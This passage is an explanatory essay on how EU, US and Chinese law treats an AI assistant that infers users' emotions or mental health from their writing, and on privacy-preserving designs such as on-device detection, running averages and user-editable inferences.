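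- From 2 December 2027, the system will also have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management and human oversight.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new date on which the rules start to apply.

The duty to inform people applies whether a system reads their emotions live or afterwards, according to the European Commission's guidelines (2026). The notice must be clear and come no later than a person's first exposure to the system. It needn't explain why the system reads emotions, but data protection law separately requires that explanation. Giving notice doesn't make the practice lawful if another rule forbids it.

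If the nurse's hospital gave its staff an assistant that judges their anger from how they type, the ban would very probably apply, even if the hospital only wanted to stop them from sending messages they would regret. If she uses her own account on her own phone during a break, the detector isn't being used on her employer's behalf, and the developer would have to inform her about it instead. This would be true even if the result stayed on her phone. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood as emotion recognition, even if only the wearer sees the result.

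It is less clear whether the Act would treat inferring reflectiveness from typing as emotion recognition, because "impulsive" isn't obviously an emotion or an intention. But the Commission wants both terms read broadly and warns against avoiding the rules by calling an emotion an "attitude". The definition excludes physical states such as fatigue, so inferring from the nurse's typing that she is tired would not count as emotion recognition, but inferring that she is angry would.

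### Inferred health data

Text-based inference still falls under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice the AI Act doesn't prohibit may be unlawful under the GDPR. A stored estimate of the nurse's mood is personal data about her. The company needs a legal basis for it, can collect only what its purpose requires, and can't keep it longer than necessary. She can ask to see it and have errors corrected.

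The GDPR is stricter about *special categories* of data, which include information about mental and physical health. A company may not process these unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice decided that the categories include information that someone could deduce from other data, such as a person's sexual orientation from the name of their partner. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the prohibition applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

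A company therefore can't easily defend itself by saying that its system only guessed. If the assistant infers from the nurse's chats that she is depressed, that label is probably health data even if she is well. A label of ordinary anger probably isn't, because it reveals little about a person's health. But "in acute distress" or "manic" could easily be health data, so a builder can't assume that every emotional label falls outside that category.

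The AI Act and the GDPR also define biometric data differently. The GDPR's definition requires that the data allow or confirm someone's unique identification, as the Commission's 2025 guidelines note, while the AI Act's doesn't. The two laws therefore single out different inferences:

| Inference | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? | Special category under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, from the words | No | Probably not |
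| Anger, from typing rhythm | Yes | Probably not, if the system doesn't use typing to identify people |
| Tiredness, from typing rhythm | No | Only if it reveals something about health |
| Depression, from the words | No | Very probably |

The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), disagreement delayed a vote planned for June, and as of 1 July 2026 the amendments still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

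### Laws that require detection

Other laws require companies to look for signs of certain mental states. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and to refer those users to crisis services.

Under the New York law, a system is a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An ordinary assistant comes closer to meeting this definition as it stores more of the nurse's history and asks more often how she feels. These features help it judge whether she has thought a request through, but a builder who adds them could bring the assistant under the law.

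California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, similarly requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made, without including personal information. They must use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, a higher standard than searching for a few keywords.

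Under draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, providers were to be able to recognise users' states. They were also to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service while protecting their privacy, and to step in if they found extreme emotions or addiction. The draft's scope was unclear. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that it could cover only AI companions or virtually all chatbots.

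The Cyberspace Administration of China's final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide "continuous" emotional interaction. The draft's definition did not include the word "continuous". The rules probably don't cover an assistant that occasionally sends a personal message, but it is harder to tell whether they cover one that somebody talks to every week about a failing friendship. Because the wording changed, providers need to check their duties in the final text rather than in summaries of the draft. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks that prompted the rules.

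The Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of AI Human-Like Interaction Services and Its Realisation*, criticise the final rules for using a single criterion to decide which users are vulnerable, and propose also considering mental state. That could protect adults in distress whom the rules now overlook. But a company would have to infer mental state from what people write, and it couldn't correct a wrong inference by checking a document, as it can with a wrong age estimate.

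### Detecting and minimising

A company may therefore have to detect sensitive mental states while keeping as little sensitive data as possible. Both requirements can apply in California alone. The state's general privacy law limits businesses to data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to their purpose. It also treats inferences about someone's psychological trends as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. Under SB 243, the same company has to look for signs of suicidal thinking while avoiding unnecessary records of it.

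An assistant can often recognise a suicidal remark, display the number of a crisis line and add one to an annual count without storing anything about the user. California's reporting rules require that count.

A system that keeps no record between conversations is less likely to detect danger that becomes visible only over several of them. If someone mentions giving away a beloved pet on Monday and asks about lethal doses on Thursday, the system can't connect the two. OpenAI's temporary safety notes are one compromise. To measure how often its system misses such danger, the company could ask volunteers for labelled conversations instead of keeping everybody's chats.

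New York requires companion apps to detect suicidal remarks. If a company also does this in the EU, the resulting label would probably be health data, so the company would need explicit consent or another exception before creating it. The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and many people in distress can consent.

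The American laws require detection of suicidal thoughts and self-harm, not ordinary anger or haste, so a builder who wants to identify impulsive messages can't use those laws to justify collecting more data about the nurse. The builder has to justify the collection by its benefit to her, and she may reasonably decide that the benefit isn't worth the extra data collection.

### Private designs and what they cost

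**Processing on the device.** The detector can run on the user's phone, so that readings and history never reach the company. A phone can run only a fairly small model, which may be enough to notice emotional language but may lose more accuracy for some groups of users than for others. The small classifier SpanEmo, for example, misread African American English as angry far more often than GPT-4o-mini did. Because the company couldn't see the readings, it would find such errors harder to discover and would again need volunteers to share theirs. The history might also disappear when the user changed phones. If the assistant itself runs on a server, the user's messages still have to be sent there.

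Deleting everything after each conversation removes most of the privacy risk for everyone, but it also removes the personal baseline. The system would treat the nurse as a new user every time, so it would raise more false alarms about blunt writers like her.

The builder can avoid much of this by keeping a few numbers instead of the messages. After each new message, the system updates the user's average:

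new average = old average + (new score − old average) / number of messages

If the nurse averages 60 over 90 messages and tonight's scores 70, her new average is 60 + 10/91, or about 60.1. The system can then delete the message. It can update the standard deviation in a similar way. The stored figures preserve her baseline and help the system interpret her tone, but they don't help with her reasons because the April question is gone. The score for how angry she usually sounds is still an emotional profile, which an advertiser or a hostile lawyer would easily understand.

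**Visible and editable inferences.** The assistant can show users what it has inferred and let them change it. The nurse could replace "often agitated" with "writes bluntly", which would improve later estimates. If she agreed to share her corrections, they would also give the builder labels from the person who knows her best. But the user who has just quarrelled could delete "often regrets late messages" and send the message anyway. Delaying edits until the next day would prevent this, but it would also leave the nurse with a false label overnight. Applying edits immediately is probably better, despite the lost accuracy, because the system is more likely to be wrong about a user than to know them better than they do. Some people will also dislike seeing an accurate description of their moods, so the assistant should show it only when asked.

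**Consent given in advance.** If users can tell the assistant in advance to hold their angry messages, they can also decide at the same time whether it may assess their state and which chats it may use. The permission should cover one purpose, so that users who agree to be asked a question before an angry message is sent don't also agree to targeted ads.

An angry user can withdraw consent to the analysis, though, because the GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. Someone who asked the assistant in the afternoon to look out for angry messages could switch off the analysis at 1:40 a.m. The assistant could still hold a message under an instruction that needs no emotion detection, such as "send nothing to her before 8 a.m.", but that would delay calm messages as well.

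The main drawback for accuracy is that the system can't help anyone who doesn't sign up. Suppose that users who opt in make 1,000 of the 10,000 requests in the earlier example. Many will have signed up because they know they can be rash, so assume that 20% of their requests are impulsive, compared with 5% overall. The imaginary detector would then catch 160 impulsive requests and raise 120 false alarms. Applied to everyone, it would catch 400 and raise 1,425. The voluntary version would miss 340 of the 500 impulsive requests, but more than half of its flags would be right. It also wouldn't assess the people who made the other 9,000 requests.
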